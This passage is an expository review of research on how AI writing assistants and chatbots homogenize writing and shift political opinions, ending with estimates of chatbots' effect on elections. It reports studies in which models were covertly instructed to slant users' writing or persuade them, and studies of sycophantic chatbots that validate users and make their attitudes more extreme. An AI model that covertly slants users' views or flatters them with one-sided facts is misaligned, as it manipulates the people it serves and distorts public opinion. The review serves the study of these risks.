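Sourati and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, and a writer's personality or background has become harder to infer from a text. They attribute this to AI, although a trend over time can have other causes.

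Two experiments from 2024 found a similar effect on ideas. Doshi and Hauser gave some writers AI-generated ideas for short stories. Compared with stories written without AI, readers rated these stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but that different users' ideas overlapped more. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

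*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. When people wrote with an opinionated AI assistant, they spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more effort evaluating and elaborating the assistant's ideas. This could make their writing more alike, because people who use the same assistant get suggestions from the same source, whereas their memories differ. If this explanation is right, people who write down their own thoughts before consulting a chatbot should end up less alike than those who don't.

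### Slanted writing assistants

A writing assistant can also change its user's opinions, even when the user only wants help with wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered its suggestions in favor of social media for one group and against it for the other.

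Participants who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

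Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences by themselves and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant. Quick writers were influenced most, but so, clearly, were those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Few people noticed the slant, and only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported and 30% of those it contradicted considered its suggestions unbalanced.

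Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, followed it up with more than 2,500 participants and more contentious subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a biased assistant moved people's views almost half a point toward its position on a five-point scale. That is about as far as one overt conversation moved opinions of universal basic income in Velez and colleagues' trial. A disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots didn't prevent the effect.

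Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the assistant's position. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest. But it indicates that reading a suggestion can be enough to influence someone.

Jakesch and colleagues consider several explanations for the assistant's influence. It was already present in people's first sentence, but it should have grown as they wrote if the assistant had persuaded them with good arguments. Another possible explanation is that people who lack a firm opinion infer one from what they have just written, an idea psychologists call self-perception theory.

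Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the effects may have been brief. In Velez and colleagues' trial, one-sided conversations about social media had a similar effect, which had almost disappeared by the ninth week. A slanted assistant in an email program could keep renewing the effect, but only for people who often write about politics.

Posts written with an assistant also reach other readers, unlike a chatbot's private answers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes what readers think of a writer and of the writer's views. If many people use the same slanted assistant to write public comments, readers may misjudge what others believe, even if the writers' own opinions haven't changed.

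### Moving both parties

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to use a chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Participants did not know that the chatbot had been told to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Most treated it like a search engine, and about 80% began by asking what the subject was.

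The slanted chatbots usually moved people in the intended direction, even when their party leaned the other way, but this did not always make the parties more alike. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, the conservative chatbot increased support among Democrats and had no clear effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed. This brought the parties closer together. On subjects that liberals usually favour, it reduced support by almost equal amounts in both parties, so the gap did not narrow.

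In another task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a budget, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final version. The table shows how their budgets changed, in percentage points of the total, when the chatbot's slant was opposite to their party's.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
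|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Each column covers only about 50 people, and most figures have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the change for veterans among Republicans could be chance. Participants who noticed the slant were no less influenced than the others, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, warnings did reduce persuasion. An explicit warning may make people more wary than their own suspicion does, although comparing people who noticed with people who didn't gives only weak evidence about the effect of noticing.

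These participants were probably easy to influence, because the topics were obscure and the city was imaginary. The result is most relevant to contests such as judicial elections, in which voters also start with little information.

### A chatbot built to moderate opinions

Johannes Walter of ZEW, a German economic research institute, built a chatbot to make people's opinions more alike. For *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), he recruited 811 Americans who did not already hold the middle position on aid to Ukraine, keeping it at its current level. A chatbot based on GPT-4o talked with some of them for up to six minutes and tried to move them to the middle from either side. The others talked with a chatbot that discussed the subject without trying to change their views.

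The moderating chatbot brought people 0.39 steps closer to the middle of a seven-point scale, relative to the comparison group. Walter describes this as a fall in polarization of about 20 percentage points. It would be a fall of about a fifth if participants started roughly two steps from the middle on average. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 steps. Most participants didn't change their answer.

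A month later, about 70% of the participants answered the same question in what looked like an unrelated survey from a different researcher, and the effect was still statistically significant. The disguise made it less likely that people were giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

The comparison chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in their existing opinions, which could exaggerate the difference between the groups. But liberals and conservatives who used it did not move further apart, so the moderating chatbot probably accounts for most of the difference.

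In a second experiment, on immigration, opinions moved toward the middle by about 10 percentage points after people talked with a chatbot, talked with a paid human persuader or read a page of text containing the same arguments. The three effects did not differ significantly. Careless first answers could explain part of this movement, as in Lin and colleagues' American follow-up, because everyone had started away from the middle and there was no untreated control group.

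Neither experiment found a significant effect on behaviour, such as contacting a member of Congress about Ukraine or giving money to someone with the opposite view on immigration. Walter also notes that the same technique could push people apart. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to bring people together or push them apart, so its effect depends on the information it provides and how readily it agrees with users.

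### When agreement pushes people apart

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on divisive topics such as gun control and abortion, with 3,285 people and four language models. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others with one instructed to challenge them. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without either instruction had no significant effect on extremity.

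The researchers then examined the effects of flattery and facts separately. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot because it validated them, but it made their attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting facts that supported their side. A chatbot that leaves out the other side's evidence may therefore be worse than one that flatters users but includes it.

Sycophancy can also harden positions outside politics. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as about 25% more in the right than people whose chatbot wasn't sycophantic. But this doesn't show whether using an ordinary chatbot pushes people apart more than using none.

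Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest, how much of a prize to redistribute, or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

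The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but the gap was still not significantly wider than among people who decided alone.

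This is probably because even a sycophantic answer contains some new information and some arguments for the other side. Users who expect flattery may also discount it. In line with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

### Which effect should win

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Most people have already heard the main arguments about abortion, so a chatbot can tell them little that would bring the two sides closer. An investment puzzle is usually new to people, and the same information helps both sides.

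A hypothetical example shows how these effects combine. Half the voters rate the rent cap at 70 out of 100, and half rate it at 30. Suppose a balanced answer moves everyone a quarter of the way toward 50, and sycophancy then moves them a fixed number of points back toward their own side. The table adds two cases in which the model is slanted against the cap.

| Chatbot's answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | Average |
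|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Balanced | 65 | 35 | 30 | 50 |
| Balanced, with 2 points of sycophancy | 67 | 33 | 34 | 50 |
| Balanced, with 8 points of sycophancy | 73 | 27 | 46 | 50 |
| Moves everyone a quarter of the way toward 40 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| Lowers every rating by 5 points | 65 | 25 | 40 | 45 |

Whether people converge depends on whether shared information brings their views together more than sycophancy drives them apart. Shared information should have the stronger effect when the subject is unfamiliar, factual questions matter and the chatbot mentions evidence on both sides. Sycophancy should have the stronger effect when users already know the arguments, the chatbot selects facts to please them and they believe it is impartial. Rathje and colleagues found that people did regard sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

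The table also shows why homogenization is a poor guide to political influence. The balanced answer closes a quarter of the gap but would not change the result, even if some voters had started near the middle, because everyone stays on the same side of 50. The answer that lowers every rating by 5 points leaves the differences between people unchanged, but it would change the vote of anyone who started between 50 and 55.

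Users' preferences could shift the balance over time. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, which gives companies a reason to make their chatbots agree with users. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings can be true if people dislike both contradiction and excessive agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no trend toward more sycophancy.

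People can also get a one-sided answer by asking a one-sided question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann say the results indicate that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their first guess. Someone who asks only for examples of failed rent caps could become more certain that rent caps fail, even if every example is accurate.

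### Shared facts and legitimate disagreement

Convergence is not always a loss. Two residents may disagree about the rent cap partly because one thinks such caps stop all new construction and the other thinks they have no effect on it. If the evidence shows a moderate effect and a chatbot tells both of them so, they should end up closer together. They may also disagree because one cares more about current tenants and the other about people who will need homes later. No fact settles that, and a chatbot that led both to the same priority would remove a legitimate disagreement.

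In Luettgau and colleagues' British experiment, people converged on facts: those who researched a subject with a chatbot believed more true statements and fewer false ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. But choices converged about as much on questions with no correct answer, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The chatbot may have pointed out consequences that people had overlooked, or it may have nudged them toward one idea of fairness, and the size of the convergence doesn't show which.

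The middle position in Walter's experiment, keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level, was a policy choice, and the right level could have been higher or lower. To distinguish learning from a loss of disagreement, researchers would have to ask people what they think is true and what they think matters most, and measure how much the answers to each question vary.

### When many decisions rest on one system

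Even accurate advice can make a group's decisions worse if everyone gets it from the same source. Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that using the same algorithm can benefit each decision-maker while reducing society's overall welfare (summarized in Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*).

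Consulting the same model can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose three council members separately investigate whether rent caps reduced construction elsewhere, and each has an 80% chance of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If all three instead rely on a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, each member is more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 85% of the time because all three are wrong whenever the chatbot is.

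This loss depends on the members' errors being independent. If all three had relied on the same mistaken newspaper article, switching to a more accurate chatbot would have helped. Television viewers also share their sources' errors, so the loss counts less against chatbots when they are compared with broadcasting.

*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) examines how people are affected when many decision-makers use the same system. If many employers screen applicants with one system, someone it misjudges may be rejected by all of them instead of just one. In an election, the equivalent would be a little-known candidate whose record a popular model describes wrongly. If a single voter made that mistake while researching the race, the candidate would lose one vote, but the model would repeat it to everyone who asked.

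### When models learn from their users

Companies train new models partly on recent text, some of which people wrote with help from earlier models. Sourati and colleagues fear a loop in which models favour common expressions, users adopt them, and the next models learn from even less varied text.

Thejaswi and colleagues analysed such a loop mathematically, for writing style rather than opinions. In one version, each writer settles on a mixture of a preferred style and the model's style:

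final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Here λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 for a writer who ignores the model to 1 for one who copies it completely. Suppose Ana would begin 2% of her sentences with "However" without the model's influence, Ben would begin 10% of his that way, and the model begins 20% of its sentences that way. If λ is one half for both writers, Ana ends up at 11% and Ben at 15%, so the gap between them falls from 8 percentage points to 4.

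If the company keeps retraining the model on equal amounts of Ana's and Ben's writing, the model's style drifts to 6%, the average of their preferences. Ana settles at 4% and Ben at 8%, still 4 points apart. In this example, retraining changes the style that people converge on, but conformity determines how closely they converge. Models personalized to each writer can preserve more variety.

If opinions worked the same way, retraining on users' text would gradually weaken a slant introduced by the company, because the model would drift toward its users' average opinion. But companies also train models on other material and can deliberately reinforce a slant. And the equations assume that a model reproduces the average of what it learns, whereas a real model may exaggerate it.

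An experiment on judging faces shows that a biased AI can pass its bias back to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's judgement and could change their answer. They changed it in about 33% of cases when the AI's judgement differed from theirs and in 0.3% when it matched. Using the AI also increased their own bias. People probably give up a snap judgement about faces more easily than a political opinion.

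Thejaswi and colleagues also explain why people might conform more than is good for everyone. A writer who adopts the standard style gains clarity and fluency, but it is readers who lose a distinctive voice. Doshi and Hauser's experiment suggests the same could apply to ideas.

### Simulated populations

Some researchers use simulations to explore how AI might change opinions as people talk to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses real examples of how language models alter the opinions expressed in human-written texts, and applies similar changes to the messages of some members of a simulated network. These members influence their neighbours, who then influence others, so a slant in AI-edited messages can also affect people who don't use AI. How far the slant spreads depends on the rules the researchers chose for how people respond to their neighbours.

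In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. A neutral chatbot had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people would otherwise only have reinforced each other's views. Chatbots instructed to agree or disagree had more influence when they had access to a user's profile. This conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personal information added very little when real people talked to chatbots.

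Language models also played the people in these discussions, and each simulated person remembered only the last four exchanges. Since models' answers vary less than people's, the simulated groups could easily converge more or less than real groups would. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test.

### Evidence from real groups

People influence each other without AI, so studies of homogenization need to compare AI with ordinary discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested three conditions, and in all of them discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group. The gap shrank by 0.56 points in groups whose members had first reflected with an AI's guidance, and by 0.37 points in the condition where it shrank least. Opinions in the AI-guided groups did not change more overall, so there was no sign that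 the AI had steered them.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) let people move between small political discussion groups while an AI suggested messages. It found no detectable relation between how often people used the suggestions and how much their differences from the people around them changed. AI could instead affect variety by making people more willing to stay in groups with mixed opinions. However, a preliminary experiment, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), found that final opinions varied more in a network of humans than in one that mixed humans and AI.

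*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined comments on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but the discussion became less hostile. Less active users' comments also became longer and more predictable in wording, which suggests that AI helped to write them. Comments on this platform may have grown more alike in style while the positions they expressed moved apart.

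These results don't show that users' beliefs became more extreme, because an AI can turn a hesitant opinion into a forceful comment without changing the writer's mind. Other events after November 2022 could also have affected the discussion.

Neither this study nor any of the experiments above measures whether a country's opinions have become less varied since 2022. A direct test would repeat survey questions for years and record how much each person used chatbots. Even then, it would be hard to show that chatbots caused any change, because ChatGPT became available to almost all Americans on the same day. Fox News, by contrast, reached some towns years before others, which let DellaVigna and Kaplan compare them.

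## Adding up effects across millions of conversations

Multiplying the measured quantities together gives estimates of chatbots' effect on a national vote ranging from about 0.001 to about 3 percentage points, or about 100 to 300,000 votes in an electorate of ten million. The range is wide mainly because a conversation has far more effect in some contests than in others, and because nobody has measured how consistently real answers favour one side.

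### The formula

The calculation has four inputs:

population shift = share reached × effect per person reached × share persisting × net direction

Net direction is the share of answers that push people toward one side minus the share that push them toward the other, assuming all of them push equally hard. It ranges from −1 to 1. If 70% of chatbot answers favour a rent cap and 30% oppose it, the net direction is 0.4.

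Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot about the rent cap, the answers shift their votes by 3 percentage points, 40% of that effect remains on polling day, and every answer favors the same side. The population shift is 0.10 × 3 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.12 percentage points, or 12 votes in every 10,000. The cap's lead or deficit changes by twice as much, because a voter who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. If half of the answers favored each side, the net direction and the population shift would both be zero.

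The 3 points in this example are points of vote share, so points on an attitude scale can't be substituted for them. The inputs also have to apply to the same group of people. An effect measured in paid participants may be larger than the effect on people who bring up politics with a chatbot unprompted.

### Three estimates for chatbots

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each input. The last column shows how much the middle estimate changes when one input goes from its low to its high value and the others stay fixed.

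| Input | Low | Middle | High | Population shift if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 3% | 8% | 15% | 0.02 to 0.12 pp |
| Effect on votes of those reached | 1.4 pp | 4 pp | 20 pp | 0.02 to 0.32 pp |
| Share persisting | 26% | 40% | 100% | 0.04 to 0.16 pp |
| Net direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.13 pp |
| **Population shift** | 0.001 pp | 0.06 pp | 3 pp | |

For reach, the middle value is the 8% of American adults who told Pew they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, as Van Green reports. The low value counts only the 40% of them who wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, a breakdown given in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*. The high value is the share of registered voters who planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

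The low estimate is the effect of the pro-Trump chatbot in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, and the middle estimate is about half the gap between opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland. The high estimate comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), in which chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points. All these chatbots had instructions to persuade, so the middle and high estimates are probably too high for an ordinary assistant with a slight slant.

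The low value for persistence comes from the same American experiment as the low value for the effect, and the middle value comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' British follow-up. The high value is for someone who asks an AI while filling out a ballot, so the effect has no time to fade. The values for net direction are guesses.

The estimate depends most on the effect per person reached. Raising it from its low value to its high one multiplies the result by 14, compared with 10 for net direction, 5 for reach and 4 for persistence. But much of the range in the effect comes from differences between contests, since the low value is from a presidential race and the high one from a question about tuition. An estimate for a single presidential race could narrow the effect to a point or two, and the largest uncertainty would then be net direction, the only input that determines which side gains.

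### Exposure and acceptance

A campaign that wanted to use a chatbot would first have to get voters to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate what this would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Like Velez and colleagues, they separate receiving a message from accepting it, a distinction they take from the political scientist John Zaller.

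Two survey experiments measured acceptance. In the first, with 5,198 participants, either a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a three-minute video of a teacher made the case for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

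To measure the cost of exposure, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. They then tried offering $1 per conversation, and worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. The table compares these methods with a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip.

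| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

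The chatbot's lower cost per vote depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this share, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, arguing that real campaigns usually have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all, although they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with it than people on Prolific. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

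Evidence from real elections supports the harsher discount. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for presidential advertising works out to about 0.01 points of vote share per advertisement seen, or roughly $440 per vote at five cents a viewing. Depending on which of these figures is right, advertising costs either several times less per vote than a chatbot or several times more.

Chen and colleagues are more confident that ordinary campaigning is easier to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes. The paid Meta advertisement reached 8,253 people, and fewer than one in 100 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and produce 21,000 votes. The chatbot's total is higher, but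 with the median discount the YouTube figure would be 294,000. A campaign can also show the same person many advertisements, whereas someone who ignored an invitation to chat may well ignore the next one.

Newer chatbots may also have an advantage in acceptance. In the first experiment of the frontier-model comparison, with 12,988 people in August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that a short video for in-state tuition raised support by 13.5 points, about 7 less than the chatbots. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement tested in the earlier study. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much as the older ones, typically 614 words per conversation instead of 281, so their advantage may come from supplying more material rather than better arguments.

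These prices don't apply to a company that already has the users. Running the chatbot cost about five cents per conversation, so if a company could produce the same lasting effect in conversations its users started themselves, it would pay about $1 per vote. The main deterrent would be the risk of losing those users if they found out.

### The same calculation for advertising

A low estimate for advertising uses the YouTube example, whose 42 million viewers are about 16% of American adults. A 0.05-point effect on those viewers is 0.008 points across all adults. The middle and high estimates come from studies that measured the effect on whole populations directly. In presidential elections, airing 22 more advertisements per resident than the opponent raised a candidate's vote share by about 0.25 points, which is the middle estimate. Rick Perry's advertisements in Texas raised his support by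 4.7 points in the weeks they aired. This is the high estimate if the election falls in such a week.

| Estimate | Chatbots | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001 pp | 0.008 pp |
| Middle | 0.06 pp | 0.25 pp |
| High | 3 pp | 4.7 pp |

Advertising has the larger estimate in each row, but the estimates vary much more between rows than between columns. Both high estimates assume that the message meets little opposition and that voters decide before its effect fades.

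The middle estimate for advertising is small largely because opposing campaigns cancel each other out. Suppose one candidate airs 100 advertisements per resident and the other airs 78. If each advertisement gains its candidate 0.0114 points, the first candidate gains 1.14 points and the second wins back 0.89, leaving the first with a net gain of 0.25. The net direction is the difference of 22 advertisements divided by the total of 178, or 0.12. If the second candidate stopped advertising, the first candidate's net gain would be more than four times as large.

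Advertising could also cancel out a chatbot's slant. If every answer in the middle case favored the same side, the shift would be 0.13 points. A campaign could offset that with about 11 extra advertisements per resident, provided they worked as well as presidential ones. The campaign could do this without knowing what the chatbot had said, as long as it knew it was behind.

### Effects that already include people not reached

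The formula should include the share reached only when the effect was measured among people who received the message. For the hidden instruction in Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, the intent-to-treat effect on hypothetical votes on universal basic income (UBI) was 1 percentage point, which already includes the 40% of people who never saw the assistant mention UBI. Multiplying that 1 point by a real company's share of voters estimates what the company could achieve with the same instruction. Multiplying by 60% as well would adjust twice for the people who weren't reached. The formula also doesn't need a separate factor for persistence if the company keeps the instruction running until the vote, because the trial measured opinions at the end of the eight weeks.

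The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. If these users were like the trial's participants, a hidden instruction in ChatGPT would shift votes by 0.44 points, with a 95% range from −0.7 to 1.6. But the participants were heavy users, because the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% use any chatbot every day. If nine in ten of those people use ChatGPT, and only they are affected, the shift falls to about 0.2 points.

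The assistant in the trial argued against whatever each person believed, so its effect can't all be counted as movement in one direction. A company promoting UBI would mainly need to persuade people who oppose UBI. If they made up half of the users, the shift toward UBI would be about half as large, or 0.1 to 0.2 points. This is close to the middle estimate above, although it comes from a quite different kind of evidence.

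### Opposite arguments may not cancel

An even split of answers produces no shift only if the arguments on both sides work equally well. Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, included 6,157 people. Some of them talked with a chatbot about in-state tuition or raising the federal minimum wage to $15. The chatbot argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

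| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

On average across the four models, arguing for a policy moved people by 21 points and arguing against it moved them by 10. If an evenly divided electorate had these conversations, half for the policies and half against, support would rise by about 5 points.

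This may not be a general rule. Supporters and opponents are different people, so the opponents may have been easier to persuade. Democrats also tend to favour both policies, and the participants came from Prolific rather than from a random sample of voters. By contrast, one overt conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial moved supporters of UBI more than opponents (0.42 standard deviations against 0.22). The assistant's occasional hidden arguments moved opponents more (0.057 against 0.022), probably because it had more opportunities to argue for UBI than against it. A company could therefore give its chatbot symmetrical instructions and still shift the average opinion.

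The estimate depends less on the model than on the contest. The most persuasive model in the table had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive one. The combined figures have margins of error of 6 to 10 points, so the ranking is uncertain, although Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. Instructions mattered about as much as the model. Telling the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence raised Claude's effect from 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. GPT-5's drop conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts were the best strategy. All of these models are more than a year old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

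### Why shared errors matter

Chatbots also make mistakes that are not meant to favour either side. Whether these mistakes affect an election depends on how strongly the errors are correlated across users.

Suppose a million voters each ask a chatbot how much a rent cap would reduce construction, and a typical answer is off by 10 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, they almost entirely cancel, and the average answer is typically off by only 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. The voters who become too pessimistic about the cap roughly balance those who become too optimistic.

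Now suppose the errors are slightly correlated, because the answers come from the same model or rely on the same web pages. For *N* answers whose errors each have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and whose pairwise correlation is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as more people ask, but the second stays the same. With a million answers and a correlation of 0.01, the two terms add up to almost exactly 0.01, so the average is typically off by 10 × √0.01, or 1 point. That is a hundred times as much as with independent errors. An average of about 100 independent answers would be just as accurate, and adding ten million more correlated answers would barely reduce the error.

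A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice by comparing a few answers. The true correlation for political answers is unknown, and similarity scores from studies of models' wording can't substitute for it.

Everyone who watches a single television broadcast hears the same mistake, so the correlation is 1 and the audience's average is off by the full 10 points. Private answers with a correlation of 0.01 would mislead the public much less than one mistaken broadcast, though much more than a million independent mistakes would. But others can more easily hear and correct the broadcast's mistake.

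A shared slant is worse than a correlated error because its direction is predictable. If the slant adds 2 points to every answer's estimate of the loss of construction, the average of a million answers will be about 2 points too high, however much individual answers vary.

Omissions can work the same way. CyberScoop describes a study in which ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. If it tends to leave out lesser-known candidates, they could all lose votes without changing the balance between the two leading candidates.

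### What the formula leaves out

If one user in four repeats an answer to two other people, and each listener's views shift a third as much as the user's did, the total effect grows by 0.25 × 2 × ⅓, or about 17%. If the same pattern continues with each new group of listeners, the increase is still only 20%. Answers would have to spread to many more people, or persuade them much more, to change the estimates substantially. Listeners can also talk users out of their new views.

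Repeated exposure could matter more. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion each week and 40% remains after a month, about 81% remains after one week. By the same arithmetic as for nightly television viewing, weekly conversations could then build up to about five times the effect of one conversation, since 1/(1 − 0.81) is a little over 5. For brief mentions, the multiple may be close to 1, because more openings did not increase the effect in Velez and colleagues' trial.

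The formula also estimates the shift in votes, not the chance of a different winner. The middle estimate of 0.06 points changes the margin between two candidates by about 0.13 points. If candidates' margins were spread evenly from a 20-point loss to a 20-point win, that change would reverse about one contest in 300. The high estimate would reverse about one in seven. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. The middle estimate would have been more than enough to change that result, though the low one would have been too small. But almost anything that moved a few hundred votes could have decided a race that close, and nobody could have known beforehand which state to target.

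When voters know little about a contest, several inputs to the total effect are likely to be high at once. Anthropic found that users more often want help deciding in such contests. They may also ask while filling out the ballot and hear little from the other side.

For a ballot measure such as the rent cap, a plausible effect is 0.17 standard deviations, the result of Velez and colleagues' test on social media. That is about 7 votes in 100 if opinion is evenly divided. If 8% of voters asked an AI about the cap just before voting and every answer leaned the same way, the cap would gain or lose about half a point of vote share, several times the middle estimate for elections in general. The 8% is the weakest number because it covers the 2026 elections as a whole, and the share of voters who ask about any one judge or measure is presumably smaller.
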